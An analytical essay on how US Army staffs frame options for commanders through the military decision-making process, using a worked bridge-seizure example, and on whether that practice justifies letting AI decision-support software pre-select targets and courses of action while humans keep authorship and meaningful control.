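# Does the staff officer's role in framing a commander's options justify letting machines select targets for decision?

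## How does a military staff prepare a decision for its commander?

Armed forces divide the work of deciding between commanders and staffs. A commander holds legal authority over a force and answers for what it does. Staff officers gather information, work out options and write the orders, but have no authority of their own to command the force. When a brigade of some four thousand soldiers attacks, one colonel has made the decision, usually after dozens of other officers have spent hours or days preparing the options. Armies have recently begun to hand parts of that preparation, including picking targets, to artificial intelligence software. One defence of this change is that commanders have always chosen from options that other people framed. Judging that defence requires knowing fairly exactly what a staff does.

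The modern staff began in Prussia. After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army in 1806, Gerhard von Scharnhorst and other reformers trained a select body of officers to plan campaigns and serve beside commanders. Under Helmuth von Moltke, its chief from 1857 to 1888, this general staff planned the wars Prussia won against Austria and France, and other countries copied it. The United States created a general staff in 1903. By then, instructors at the Army's school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, were teaching a fixed format for orders and a German way of reasoning through tactical problems. In the First World War, General John Pershing's headquarters in France borrowed the French system of numbered staff sections. Unlike a Prussian commander, who shared responsibility for a decision with his chief of staff, a US Army commander bears it alone.

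Staff sections still go by number. In a battalion or brigade, the S-1 handles personnel, the S-2 intelligence, the S-3 operations and the S-4 supply, and an executive officer runs the whole staff. A division uses the letter G instead of S and has a chief of staff. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a lessons-learned paper on large-scale combat, Major John Harrell (2026) counts more than 580 posts in the headquarters of some US divisions, only nine of them in the full-time planning cell.

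The US Army calls its planning routine the military decision-making process. It has seven steps, whose names have hardly changed since the U.S. Army's 1997 manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*. The full description was in the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) until 2022, when, *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* (Stenson, 2022) reports, the Army moved it into a manual devoted to planning. The newest edition of that manual that Harrell lists dates from November 2024. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) predates the planning manual and draws on the 2014 one, but it breaks the steps down into the tasks that officers perform.

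### From the order to the commander's guidance

Suppose a brigade receives an order from its division to seize a bridge over a river, intact, in 36 hours' time.

In the first step, receipt of mission, someone in the operations or planning section alerts the staff. The officers collect maps, the division's order and whatever intelligence exists, and each section updates its running estimate, a standing summary of the facts and assumptions in its field. These summaries already tend to include advice. One technique suggested in the U.S. Army guide is to write a fact, its significance and a recommendation in three columns. For example, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel, which is enough to manoeuvre for only another 24 hours, so the staff should request 400,000 gallons more and set a line beyond which the brigade will not advance, in case the fuel doesn't arrive.

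At this stage the commander is mainly concerned with time. With the staff, the commander judges how long planning will take, how tired and how experienced the planners are, and whether to run the full process. As a rule the headquarters keeps at most a third of the available time and leaves the rest for subordinate units, which must make their own plans. For the bridge, that gives the headquarters twelve hours to produce an order and leaves the battalions twenty-four. The commander also gives some initial guidance, and the staff sends out a warning order so the battalions can start preparing.

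Mission analysis, the second step, takes the largest share of those twelve hours if the staff follows the current planning manual. In *Planning* (2025), Esli Pitts, a retired colonel who used to observe and coach units in training, notes that the manual allots 30 percent of the time to this step and 20 percent to developing options. The brigade would spend a little over three and a half hours working out what the mission requires and just under two and a half developing ways to accomplish it.

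The staff searches the division's order for stated and implied tasks. According to Pitts, a good staff that reads "conduct a river crossing" asks where the river is narrow enough, whether the ground on the approaches is firm, how steep the banks are and where a crossing is impossible, while a weak one copies the phrase into a list. Meanwhile, the intelligence section works out what the enemy has and might do with it. Pitts also wants the staff to state the problem as the hardest thing the unit must do and what makes it hard. For the brigade, the problem might be how to reach the far bank before the defenders can blow up the bridge, given that anti-tank weapons cover the only road and explosives may already be on the bridge.

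After the staff briefs its findings, the commander gives guidance, which is the most important thing a commander contributes before any options exist. Commander's guidance is what the commander tells the staff, before and during planning, about purpose, limits, acceptable risk and the options to develop. It can be specific. ArmyStudyGuide's *Military Decision Making Process MDMP*, an unofficial study aid for soldiers, lists thirteen elements of guidance, the first of which is which friendly and enemy courses of action the staff should work on, and in what order. The brigade commander might want the bridge left standing above all else, rule out artillery fire on the town beside it, accept a risky night move, and tell the staff to look closely at a ford six kilometres upstream. This guidance limits how the staff can frame the problem. Doctrine calls for it at least three times (on receiving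 the order, after mission analysis, and before the staff finishes its own order), though Pitts adds that not every commander gives it.

### Making the options and trying them out

A course of action is a broad plan for accomplishing a mission. The staff usually puts two or three to the commander, and developing them is the third step in preparing the decision. The staff compares the two sides' strength, generates options, places forces on the map against the enemy's, refines each concept, decides which headquarters will control which units, and produces a sketch and a short written statement of each plan.

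Rules of thumb help planners develop options. Planners commonly want three attackers for each defender at the point of attack, and Pitts cites the Army guide's ratio of 18 to 1 for breaking into a defended urban area, which would matter if the bridge led into the town. Planners can also develop options from risks. In the U.S. Army's *Risk-Decision Methodology*, they list several ways to counter each danger and build different plans around them. For example, artillery can suppress enemy air defences, but a deception that draws the enemy's attention elsewhere might work equally well.

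Suppose the brigade's staff begins with six ideas. It then applies five screening tests to each and should drop any option that fails one.

| Test | What it requires | A bridge plan that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The force can do it with the time, space and resources it has | A landing that needs twenty helicopters when the brigade can get six |
| Acceptable | The expected gain justifies the cost and the risk | A daylight charge that would probably succeed and cost half a battalion |
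| Suitable | It accomplishes the mission within the commander's intent and guidance | A bombardment that kills the defenders and drops the bridge into the river |
| Distinguishable | It differs from the other options in substance | The same attack down the road with another battalion in front |
| Complete | It covers the whole mission, including support and what follows success | A plan to take the bridge with no provision for holding it against a counterattack |

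An officer can test feasibility largely by arithmetic, using fuel, distance and the number of aircraft. Arithmetic can't settle acceptability, which depends on judgments such as how many soldiers' lives a bridge is worth, and the staff can only estimate what its commander would tolerate. Distinguishability compares plans with each other, so it doesn't apply when there is only one. In the Army's general guidance on problem solving, suitability includes whether a solution is legal and ethical.

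Two bridge plans remain. One sends tanks straight down the road at night behind smoke, and the other sends infantry across the ford to take the bridge from the far side. The staff briefs both to the commander, who can intervene before anyone has analysed either in depth. The US Marine Corps plans in much the same way. In Marine Corps University's training lesson *4-56 COA Selection*, the commander tells the planners that they may have to modify a course of action or combine two of them. Our colonel could combine the two bridge plans by having the tanks make a noisy feint on the road while the infantry crosses upstream.

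Before the fourth step, the commander should also have set the criteria for evaluating plans. These criteria are for ranking the options that have passed the screening tests. In Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander names tempo, risk, supply, political considerations, the effect on the enemy's main sources of strength and likely friendly casualties. Setting the criteria first prevents the commander and staff from choosing them later to suit a plan they already favour.

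The fourth step is course of action analysis, or wargaming. The staff plays each plan through against an enemy who reacts. The operations officer announces a move, the intelligence officer answers as the enemy commander would, and the operations officer responds. The other sections say what each turn would demand of supply, artillery, engineers or medical units. Staffs can work through the battle in belts across the ground, along one avenue of advance from start to finish, or inside a box drawn around a critical area such as a crossing site, which would suit the bridge. Suppose the staff is playing the ford plan, and the intelligence officer has the defenders notice the infantry halfway over. The operations officer replies by starting the feint earlier, and the engineer points out that the far bank will be too soft for vehicles after the first forty. The plan now has a trigger for the feint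 and a limit on traffic. Nobody had seen the need for either in the sketch.

The staff records all this in a synchronisation matrix, a chart of which unit does what, when and on what signal. Pitts thinks this is the document that turns a concept into something a unit can execute, but he has watched tired staffs wargame in the middle of the night and answer "no change" to turn after turn.

### Comparison, approval and orders

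In the fifth step the staff sets the surviving plans side by side and settles on a recommendation. It may simply list advantages and disadvantages. Often it uses a decision matrix, in which each plan gets a score on each criterion and each criterion gets a weight. A plan's total is the sum of weight times score:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

A staff might compare an attack by road with one across a river ford on casualties, speed and simplicity, giving the better plan 1 and the worse plan 2 on each, so that the lower total wins. The road attack is faster and simpler but would cause more casualties. With equal weights, the road totals 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the ford 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so the staff recommends the road. If casualties count three times as much, the road totals 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 and the ford 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, so the staff recommends the ford, even though nothing about the river or the enemy has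 changed. The executive officer or chief of staff usually proposes the weights with the commander's guidance in mind, so a commander who wants to understand a recommendation has to ask about them. In April 2016 the Army issued a change to its 2014 manual that corrected errors in how to weight the criteria.

Approval is the sixth step. The S-3 briefs the results, the staff recommends, and the commander decides. The commander may accept the recommendation, choose the other plan, alter one, merge the two, or reject both and send the staff back to develop new courses of action. If the commander makes large changes or brings in a new plan, the staff should wargame that version before writing the order, because nobody has tested it yet. All this takes time that a tired staff would rather not lose. In From the Green Notebook's *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (2018), a former Army trainer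 describes section heads who hope for a quick yes and dread an order to rework the plan or, worse, draw up another.

Once the commander has chosen, the staff sends another warning order and then, in the seventh step, turns the plan into an order. The S-3 writes the main body while the other sections draft annexes on subjects such as artillery, supply and communications. The commander reviews and approves the order. The battalions have often begun planning hours earlier from the warning orders, which is one reason a late change of mind by the commander is disruptive. A related procedure, with its own lists and meetings, governs the choice of what to strike and supports the plan for the whole force.

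### When time is short

Harrell estimates that a properly staffed division planning cell needs about two days to complete the full process, and considers it unrealistic to do this every day, especially for several courses of action.

Commanders who lack time for the full process can shorten it in a few ways, most of which reduce the number of options. Suppose a drone sees enemy engineers on the bridge and the brigade has three hours. The commander can ask for fewer plans or dictate a single one, such as using the ford. The staff then checks that the plan can work, quickly wargames the one or two moments most likely to go wrong, and issues a short order by voice, with the written version to follow. With only one plan, the staff skips the comparison step and the test of distinguishability. The commander does more of the framing than in the full process, and the staff does more of the checking.

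During a battle, units can use an even quicker routine, the rapid decision-making and synchronization process, which starts from an order already in force. The commander and staff notice that events have departed from the plan, decide whether the difference matters, and adjust. They look for a timely, good-enough answer within the commander's stated intent rather than the best of several.

Staffs also skip steps that no one intended them to skip. In most of the large division exercises that Harrell's organisation observes, staffs skip the wargame and publish the order without anyone having played the enemy. Pitts saw inexperienced battalion staffs try to shorten the process before they had learned it and produce orders with too little detail. Commanders may not be able to tell from an approval briefing that this work is missing unless they ask.

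### Four terms

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to gather data, produce assessments and recommend options to a human decision-maker. At the bridge, such a system might search drone imagery, mark probable anti-tank positions and rank the places where infantry could cross.

In machine curation, software filters, ranks and displays options before a human chooses among them. If the system finds forty possible crossing sites and shows the S-3 three of them, the curation includes the order of those three and the omission of the other thirty-seven.

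A person is the author of a decision if it expresses their own judgement and they can give reasons for it. Someone can be legally responsible for a decision without being its author in this sense. A colonel who signs an order unread is still responsible for the attack, but could not explain why the infantry went by the ford, and so is not the author of that choice.

Meaningful human control is the standard that humans must exercise real, not just nominal, control over the use of force. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the international debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. States and scholars still disagree about what meets the standard, including how much a person must know about a target before their approval counts as control.

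## What does the argument from staff practice claim?

Military leaders who defend AI in targeting usually point out that a person makes the final decision. On 11 March 2026, twelve days into the American campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which was running the campaign, released a video about the war. American forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets. Cooper said that AI tools could cut work that used to take hours or even days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). He made the same point at a Pentagon briefing in April, saying that humans were "always in the loop" (New Kerala, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, 2026).

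Others make the same distinction. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, US commanders separate AI that supports the steps leading to a strike from AI that controls them. A Brazilian design, *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), requires human approval of every recommendation that could affect a weapon.

A human's final approval may mean little if software has already made most of the important choices. A Breaking Defense article (2026) warns that algorithms could make weighty choices, from positioning forces to prioritising targets, long before a human decides, and so constrain the human unacceptably. The reply from staff practice is that staff officers have always made choices like these before the commander saw anything, and people still call the attack the commander's decision.

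### The premises

Set out in full, the argument from staff practice has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Commanders choose from options that other people framed.
2. Those choices are still the commanders' own.
3. Machine curation frames options in the same relevant way as a staff does.
4. So when commanders choose from options that software framed, those choices are also their own.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have defended the whole of it in print. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* comes closest. It argues that humans stay in the loop because targeting is still a command process in which commanders keep authority over acceptable risk. It addresses who holds authority, but not why a commander's choice from a machine's options would express the commander's own judgement.

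Descriptions of AI as staff are easier to find. Three captains writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point call it "artificial staff support" after a brigade exercise at Fort Polk, but they did not ask it for courses of action there, so their label is little help to anyone who wants software to frame the options. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) go much further in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. They include "AI Staff Officer" in the index terms for a design that would automate the planning phase. They list the decision on a course of action as the last part of that phase, and no staff officer may make that decision. However, they also present such systems as support for commanders, so they may mean only that the system would recommend a course of action.

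Plenty of evidence shows that software can do staff work. An international relations scholar and reserve officer argues in Defense One (2025) that AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through several steps, can take over routine staff tasks and shrink headquarters. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) discusses COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that with the Maven Smart System, an AI decision-support system, 20 people in an American corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

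But a machine that does much of the staff's work may still not frame options in the relevant way, because the commander may be unable to ask it why an option was left out, as they could ask a staff officer.

### A weak version and a strong one

The weak version of the argument is that a commander can still be the author of a decision when others have framed the options. This needs no premise about machines. If even one colonel has been the author of a choice between two plans that a staff drew up, then the weak version is true, and pre-selection does not always void human control.

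The strong version claims that a commander who uses a given AI system remains as much the author of the decision as one who relies on a staff. This depends on the premise that the software frames options in the same relevant way as a staff, which has to be shown for a particular system in a particular use. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) complain that critics attack "AI" in general, when a criticism of one military system often doesn't apply to another. The same is true of defences. Their examples include a program that summarises intercepted Russian speech and Lavender, an Israeli system that uses phone records, social media connections and changes of address to score how likely individuals are to pose a threat. A commander could be the author of a decision based on the speech summaries without being the author of one based on the scores.

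The two versions are easy to confuse. Commanders have never seen every option, which is a good reply to a critic who wants them to, but it doesn't answer the objection in Breaking Defense to *unacceptable* constraint. To answer that objection, the strong version has to show that a system's constraint is acceptable.

Cooper's statement doesn't establish either version, because it only identifies who makes the final decision, and a colonel can make the final decision by signing an order without reading it.

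### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy concludes that people should accept a new case because it is like one they already accept. Counting similarities and differences is a poor way to test such an argument. Staff officers and software can both produce three options and a recommendation, and only the officers sleep, draw pay and wear uniforms, but none of this settles whether people who accept the officers' role should also accept the software's.

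The argument from staff practice depends on why the staff case is acceptable. Suppose a commander's choice among options prepared by staff is the commander's own because certain conditions hold. If the same conditions hold when software prepares the options, that choice is the commander's own too. If any condition is missing, staff practice gives no support on that point, however similar the two cases look. Differences between staff and software matter to the argument only if they affect these conditions.

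Speed by itself is irrelevant, since a clerk who types twice as fast does not make the colonel's decision any less her own. It becomes relevant when it removes the time in which she would have weighed the plans. The fact that software isn't human matters only if something in C, such as being answerable for bad work, requires a human. Differences can also favour the machine. A program that found forty crossing sites can keep all forty and display them on request, whereas a tired staff may have forgotten the ones it dropped.

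Once C is stated, the analogy adds little, because anyone can check a system against C directly. They can check a staff the same way, and some staffs will fail.

### Two ways to resist

A critic can accept that the colonel was the author of her choice but deny that approving a machine's targets is like choosing among a staff's options. One way to do so is to offer a different precedent. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, starts from air defence, where automated systems have proposed targets to human operators for decades. Those operators could usually approve or stop an attack, but they often had only a couple of seconds to decide, understood the system poorly, and faced sudden demands after long spells of idleness. Bode counts such difficulties among the factors in the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and in two cases of friendly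 fire during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An officer who approves targets on a screen may have more in common with these operators than with the colonel. Bode also warns that such practice can lower the standard for human control, because what militaries have got used to becomes what counts as adequate.

The other objection is that staff-framed decisions were never fully the commander's. This doubt predates the present software. Vego (2018), in *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process*, recalls that commanders traditionally reached combat decisions through the "commander's estimate of the situation", a term that put the commander at the centre. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adds psychological evidence, citing experiments in which describing information in terms of gains or of losses changed what people decided. It treats "meaningful human deliberation"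 as a prerequisite for meaningful human control. Wood and colleagues likewise think that framing can predispose people to accept a recommendation even when the decision is entirely theirs.

Staff officers' briefings can produce the same framing effects that critics of military AI often cite against machines in particular. Unless screens frame options more powerfully than officers do, these effects count against the premise that commanders' choices were their own when staff framed the options, not against the analogy between staff and software.

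If the critic is right that commanders only partly authored the decisions they made from options framed by their staff, a defender can still argue that software makes this no worse. But armies may have tolerated partial authorship because the rest of the judgement belonged to other officers in the same headquarters, who knew the mission and would have to live with the result. If software takes over those officers' part, their share of the judgement may belong to developers who never saw the mission, or to nobody.

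The two objections are also in tension. The more strongly a critic claims that staffs were already deciding for their commanders, the less the critic can claim that a machine would take authorship away from those commanders.

### Six conditions

So what is C? The staff process suggests six conditions that make a staff-framed choice the commander's own:

1. The commander sets the purpose and the criteria beforehand.
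2. The options really differ.
3. There is time to weigh them.
4. The commander can question the framers, and they give their true reasons.
5. The commander can amend or refuse the options.
6. The framers answer for their work, and other people can object to it.

One way to test the list is to remove one condition at a time from the example of the brigade and its bridge while keeping the other five.

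One condition is that the commander sets the purpose and criteria. For example, a new colonel arrives to find that her staff, without guidance, has decided that speed and simplicity each matter as much as casualties, and has therefore dropped a slower plan in which fewer people would have died. She has two good plans left, an hour to think and candid officers to question, and she chooses one of the plans. By setting the weights, her officers have decided how many soldiers' lives a bridge is worth, which was her decision to make. This case is less clear-cut than some of the others because she could still find the slower plan by asking what they dropped and why. The condition matters most when a commander wouldn't know to ask, or when the staff has discarded too many options to ask about.

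Software always has criteria, because somebody must decide what it should maximise. The philosopher Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, illustrates this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo would choose a 90 percent chance of a narrow win over an 89 percent chance of a crushing one, because its developers built it to maximise the probability of winning and ignore the margin. The developers' choice does no harm in a board game, but in a war such a choice belongs in the commander's guidance. The Breaking Defense article proposes building the commander's intent into the software, so that the process need not stop for approval at every step. This might satisfy the condition about purpose and criteria, but it would leave the other five open.

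In the next case, the options are too similar. The colonel has given full guidance, and her staff sincerely believes that the two best plans are an attack down the road led by one battalion and the same attack led by another. She questions the officers at length and picks the battalion that has had more sleep. She is the author of that choice but not of the choice of road, because no one offered her an alternative to it. Authorship covers only the differences between the options, so a commander can be the author of one part of a plan and not of another. A single proposal can still pass this test if rejecting it is a real option for her, since attacking and not attacking are very different.

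A commander might have two honest, distinct plans but only twenty seconds to choose between them. Her staff would answer any question and change any line, but she would have no time to ask. If she chose to ford the river and someone asked why, she could repeat the heading on the slide and little else. Experienced officers do sometimes decide well in seconds, and a colonel who had lain awake thinking about that river might need only five. The commander needs enough time to use her own judgement, and how much depends on what she has already thought through.

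In extreme cases, no preparation would help. Simpson imagines a future version of the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, which must engage 1,000 targets within five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the firing. That leaves five milliseconds per target. The operator is in the loop, but Simpson doubts that she is responsible for the individual strikes, and he thinks it would be exploitative to put her there so that the blame falls on her. In a less extreme vignette from The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, an officer has ninety seconds, thirty of which go to the legal officer, to authorise a strike on a target that a partner's intelligence cell has studied for sixteen hours.

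Questioning is harder to replace than it looks, because the framers must give their *true* reasons. Suppose an operations officer dislikes the ford because it would give a rival's battalion the leading role. He tells the colonel that the banks are too soft for vehicles. She questions him, he answers every question, and she sends the brigade down the road. She has reasons, but he made them up to steer her, so the decision is at least partly his. If he had been honestly mistaken about the banks, her decision would have been bad but still her own.

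With software, the commander may get no usable reasons at all. In another of Simpson's examples, a system recommends sending a tank into a town where any trained officer would send infantry on foot. The recommendation might rest on good intelligence that few enemy infantry are in the streets and that speed will dislodge the defenders before they finish digging in. If the commander can't see those assessments, the only guide is the system's general reliability. *From Reliability to Fit* explains that this is weak support for a plan, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on spurious correlations. The Brazilian design would attach to each recommendation a justification traceable to the data the software consulted. This would be useful, but a list of sources doesn't necessarily explain why one option ranked above another.

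Simpson argues that commanders have a duty to follow such a system's recommendations if their army knows that these serve its objectives better and put its people and civilians at less risk, and that responsibility then shifts towards the institutions that tested and authorised the software. This may be a good defence of machine-framed decisions, but it gives up the claim that the commander is still their author, so it can't be combined with the argument from staff practice.

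Defenders of targeting software tend to stress that commanders can reject its recommendations. The Israeli legal scholar Tal Mimran told SIGNAL Media that Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes buildings and other structures as targets, is a support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also reports his claim that lawyers and commanders sometimes send its proposals back, alongside much more critical accounts.

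Suppose the colonel lacks this freedom because the division has ordered her to pick one of her staff's two plans exactly as written. She would rather combine them, with a feint on the road to cover the crossing, but has to take the ford plan alone. The order she signs doesn't express her judgement that the two should go together. A voter is in much the same position, because the vote is the voter's own but the winning party's programme is not. Permission to refuse also has to be usable, since a commander who can refuse only by bringing the headquarters to a halt will not do so often. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls the phrase "human in the loop" too thin and says that authorised people should be able to override an output without breaking the workflow.

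Finally, suppose the planners are a hired team who will leave in the morning. They are honest and answer all the colonel's questions, but nothing will happen to them if the far bank turns out to be a bog, and nobody outside the team may comment on the plans. The colonel can't test the ground herself, so she chooses the ford partly because an engineer vouched for it. That is a decent reason if the engineer has something to lose by being careless and others had the chance to contradict him. Here neither is true, so she can only hope he is right.

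Of the six conditions, this one has the loosest connection to authorship, because it arguably bears on how good the decision is and not on whose it is. But if the author of a decision must be able to give reasons for it, a commander who relies on work she couldn't check should be able to explain why relying on it was sensible.

In American headquarters, the command's lawyer is one of the people with standing to object. General John Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, told Breaking Defense (2021) that when life-and-death decisions were made in Afghanistan, a few officers, including the lawyer, would stand around a mapboard or a screen, and "the lawyer always got a say". Those discussions usually took some time, but Murray expected that commanders in a future war of long-range missiles and robot swarms would not have even thirty seconds for them.

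## How far is a decision the commander's own when the staff framed it?

The argument from staff practice rests on the assumption that a commander's choice among options prepared by staff is the commander's own. Some officers and military scholars doubt this, for reasons unrelated to software.

### Vego's charge

Vego, a professor at the US Naval War College, complained in 2018 that American doctrine had greatly reduced the commander's part in making decisions. The staff briefs the commander at almost every step, and he argues that a fully involved commander would not need these briefings. For example, a colonel who had helped work out where her brigade could cross a river would not need a briefing on the crossing sites.

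Vego finds the same tendency in the manuals' wording. The Army's guides split mission analysis into 18 substeps, and the commander's intent, a short statement of the result the commander wants, comes fifteenth, "almost an afterthought". The 2014 manual had the chief of staff or executive officer brief that intent. The step in which the commander picks a plan is called "approval", and Vego wants a separate last step called "decision". He would also have only the commander write the assessment of the situation and the decision, in the first person, with contributions from the staff. Ideally, he thinks, a tactical commander would sit through no briefings.

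Vego's evidence comes almost entirely from manuals, and he offers no observations of headquarters at work. A list of 18 substeps shows fairly well how a staff spends its time, but it is a poor guide to what a commander is thinking. A commander can also use a briefing to take control of a plan. In the bridge example, the colonel could combine her staff's two plans into a feint and a crossing only because somebody had presented both to her.

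Army doctrine describes the same process very differently, holding that commanders are the most important participants and "drive the operations process" (quoted in Wharton 2024, *What Are My Options?*). Wharton, a lieutenant colonel in command of a unit, recalls that as a captain he used to bring his boss finished solutions and could not understand why they were received coolly. Now that he is the boss, he wants options, because they let him decide where to accept risk. He might accept more danger to his soldiers in the first phase of an operation than in the second, or more risk of failure in a supporting attack than in the main one. He says that a commander who seems to blend two courses of action is really picking pieces to build their own approach. This describes well how someone could be the author of a decision made from other people's material, but it is one commander's account of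 what he asks for, in an article written to teach staff officers a skill he says he lacked at their stage.

Another defence concerns the quality of the decision. The Army's 2005 planning manual, quoted in Duggan's *Coup d'Oeil* (2005), held that generating and comparing several options makes a headquarters consider all the relevant factors, works well in unfamiliar situations and helps inexperienced leaders make up for their lack of experience. That may all be true, but it doesn't answer Vego, because the method makes up for a colonel's inexperience partly by having other people do some of her thinking.

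Duggan, who teaches strategy at Columbia Business School, suspects that the official method often has little to do with how officers decide. He argues that experienced commanders see a plan early and then dutifully fill in the required formats, even where these don't match how they thought. If he is right, Vego has mistaken the paperwork for a record of how commanders decide, and some commanders' plans are more their own than their slides suggest.

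### When the commander proposes and the staff tests

Duggan draws on the psychologist Gary Klein, who followed firefighters, emergency nurses and soldiers and asked them how they had made particular decisions. At first they credited intuition. When Klein pressed them, he found a process that he and two colleagues described in 1989 as the recognition-primed decision model.

In this model, an experienced person recognises a situation as typical of a kind, and so knows what to expect next, which cues matter, which goals are plausible and what to do. They then imagine carrying out that action. They do it if it works in the imagination, adjust it if it nearly works, and consider another only if it fails. A colonel who has crossed defended rivers in training might think of the ford at once, picture vehicles sinking into the far bank, and settle on sending the infantry across first, without comparing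 the ford with any other option.

The military planning process rests on the opposite assumption, that people find a good plan by developing several and comparing them. The evidence for this is weaker than its place in doctrine suggests. Klein and colleagues found that the first move skilled chess players thought of was usually a good one, and Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab found that when skilled decision-makers dropped their first idea for a later one, the later one tended to be markedly worse. But these experts were doing things they had done thousands of times, and few colonels have that kind of experience with, for example, attacking across a river.

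In 1999 Klein and John Schmitt, a former Marine captain, turned the model into a planning method for a whole headquarters. The commander, alone or with a few key officers, chooses a base course of action while still working out what the mission requires. The staff then works out the details and looks for flaws that would disqualify the plan. If the staff finds a much better option, it compares the two by imagining how each would unfold, without scoring them on a common list of criteria. A wargame then tests the plan against the enemy's likely moves, and if the plan survives, the staff writes the order. This method removes the stages in which a staff compares options and seeks approval for one of them.

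Peter Thunholm, a Swedish officer and researcher, ran the most rigorous test, in which division-level planning groups in the Swedish Army used either a variant of this method or the Swedish version of the standard process. The groups that worked from a single plan were about 20 percent faster. Their plans were also somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation, while the other groups kept closer to doctrinal templates. Sweden adopted a variant of the method, and its National Defence College switched to teaching only that variant for tactical planning. But the test covered only planning, so it doesn't show how the plans would have fared against an enemy.

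An American trial in 2003 gave a larger figure on weaker evidence. An Army laboratory ran it for two weeks at Fort Leavenworth with a brigade staff of retired senior officers and serving officers from several other laboratories, as well as a notional higher headquarters and several subordinate battalion commanders. After two days of training, the staff spent five days using the method in a scenario set around the Caspian Sea, planning and carrying out three offensive operations before planning a stability mission. Researchers watched, handed out questionnaires and interviewed the main participants, who estimated that the method took at least 30 percent less time than the standard process.

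The 30 percent figure compares what the participants had just done with what they remembered, because no second staff planned the same operations in the standard way. People who developed the method also wrote the manual for the trial and reported the results. Participants worried that they rushed through mission analysis to get to the plan. Some pointed out that a commander in battle might be too distracted to supply a plan, and in the next run the deputy commander supplied it instead. A commander who doesn't know the kind of mission will produce worse plans with this method, although an inexperienced staff would probably do badly with either method.

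In the standard process the officers propose plans and the colonel tests them with questions. This method reverses those roles. If someone asks why the infantry went by the ford, she can say what she saw in the ground that made her think of it. Her officers have shaped the plan by finding out where it would fail, but it is still based mainly on her judgement.

The reversal makes it harder to object, because an officer who dislikes the ford can no longer put the road beside it and let the colonel see for herself. He has to tell her that her idea is bad. The trial included two techniques that make this easier. In a "premortem", planners suppose that the plan has already failed and explain why, which makes finding fault part of everyone's job. It was optional, but the staff insisted on it in every round and kept moving it earlier. In the "commander's interview", officers question the commander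 about the reasons behind the preferred plan. A single plan also has a tactical weakness. The Company Leader's *Commander's Decisions* (2020) warns that if the commander directs one plan against the enemy's most likely move, and the enemy makes the most dangerous move instead, the unit has to adjust in a hurry, often while fighting.

In 2003, the officers at Fort Leavenworth mostly wanted help picturing the battlefield and a way to sketch the commander's idea and send it out quickly. They never asked for a tool to generate or evaluate courses of action. Their requests are weak evidence of what today's software could do for a headquarters, but officers who already had a plan from their commander saw no need for a machine to suggest others.

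### How a staff steers

Chersicla (2023), in *A Lesson from History*, defines what officers call a "throwaway" course of action as one that a planner presents expecting the commander to reject it. He gives three reasons why planners do this. Some want to push the commander towards the plan they prefer, some think they already know what the commander wants and see no point in working up alternatives, and some have run out of time.

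The practice seems to be common. In the U.S. Army article on risk and decisions, Lance Brender, a retired major who taught the planning process, describes staffs as "habituated" to producing one directed course of action, meaning one the commander asked for, with two throwaways. So a slide with one serious plan and two feeble ones can come about in opposite ways. The operations officer may have wanted the ford and added two bad plans to persuade the colonel to choose it. Or the colonel may have demanded the ford on the first morning, and her staff added two bad plans because the format requires three. The slide would look the same in both cases, but in the second the decision is entirely the colonel's and the comparison plays no part in it.

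Brender thinks the extra plans are worth doing properly. The two that the commander turns down can still serve as fallbacks, or as deceptions the enemy will believe, but only if the plans could have worked.

Weak options can also change the result of a decision matrix without anyone arguing for them. In the matrix for the bridge, each option's ranks are added with equal weights, and the lowest total wins. The road ranked first on speed and simplicity and second on casualties, so it beat the ford by 4 to 5. Suppose the operations officer now adds two crossings, one at a ford much further upstream and one in assault boats. Both are slower and more complicated than the near ford, and both would lose more lives than the near ford but fewer than the road. The road then drops to fourth on casualties, which raises its total to 6, and the near ford wins with 5.

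| Plan | Speed | Simplicity | Casualties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Near ford | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Far ford | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Boats | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The near ford now beats the road by 5 to 6, although the staff has learned nothing new about either. Ranks show the order of the plans but not how far apart they are. On casualties, the two new plans rank between the near ford and the road, which pushes the road from second place to fourth even though it is no deadlier than before. On speed and simplicity, the new plans rank behind both, so the near ford keeps its place.

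The officer could have done this without lying, and perhaps without intending the effect. Both new plans could pass the staff's screening tests, since no test checks whether another plan is better on every criterion. The Borda count, a voting method that adds up voters' rankings in the same way, has the same weakness. A colonel who knows about this weakness can ask to see the matrix with only the road and the ford in it. She can also have her staff remove any plan that another plan beats on every criterion before ranking the rest, which here restores the road's win.

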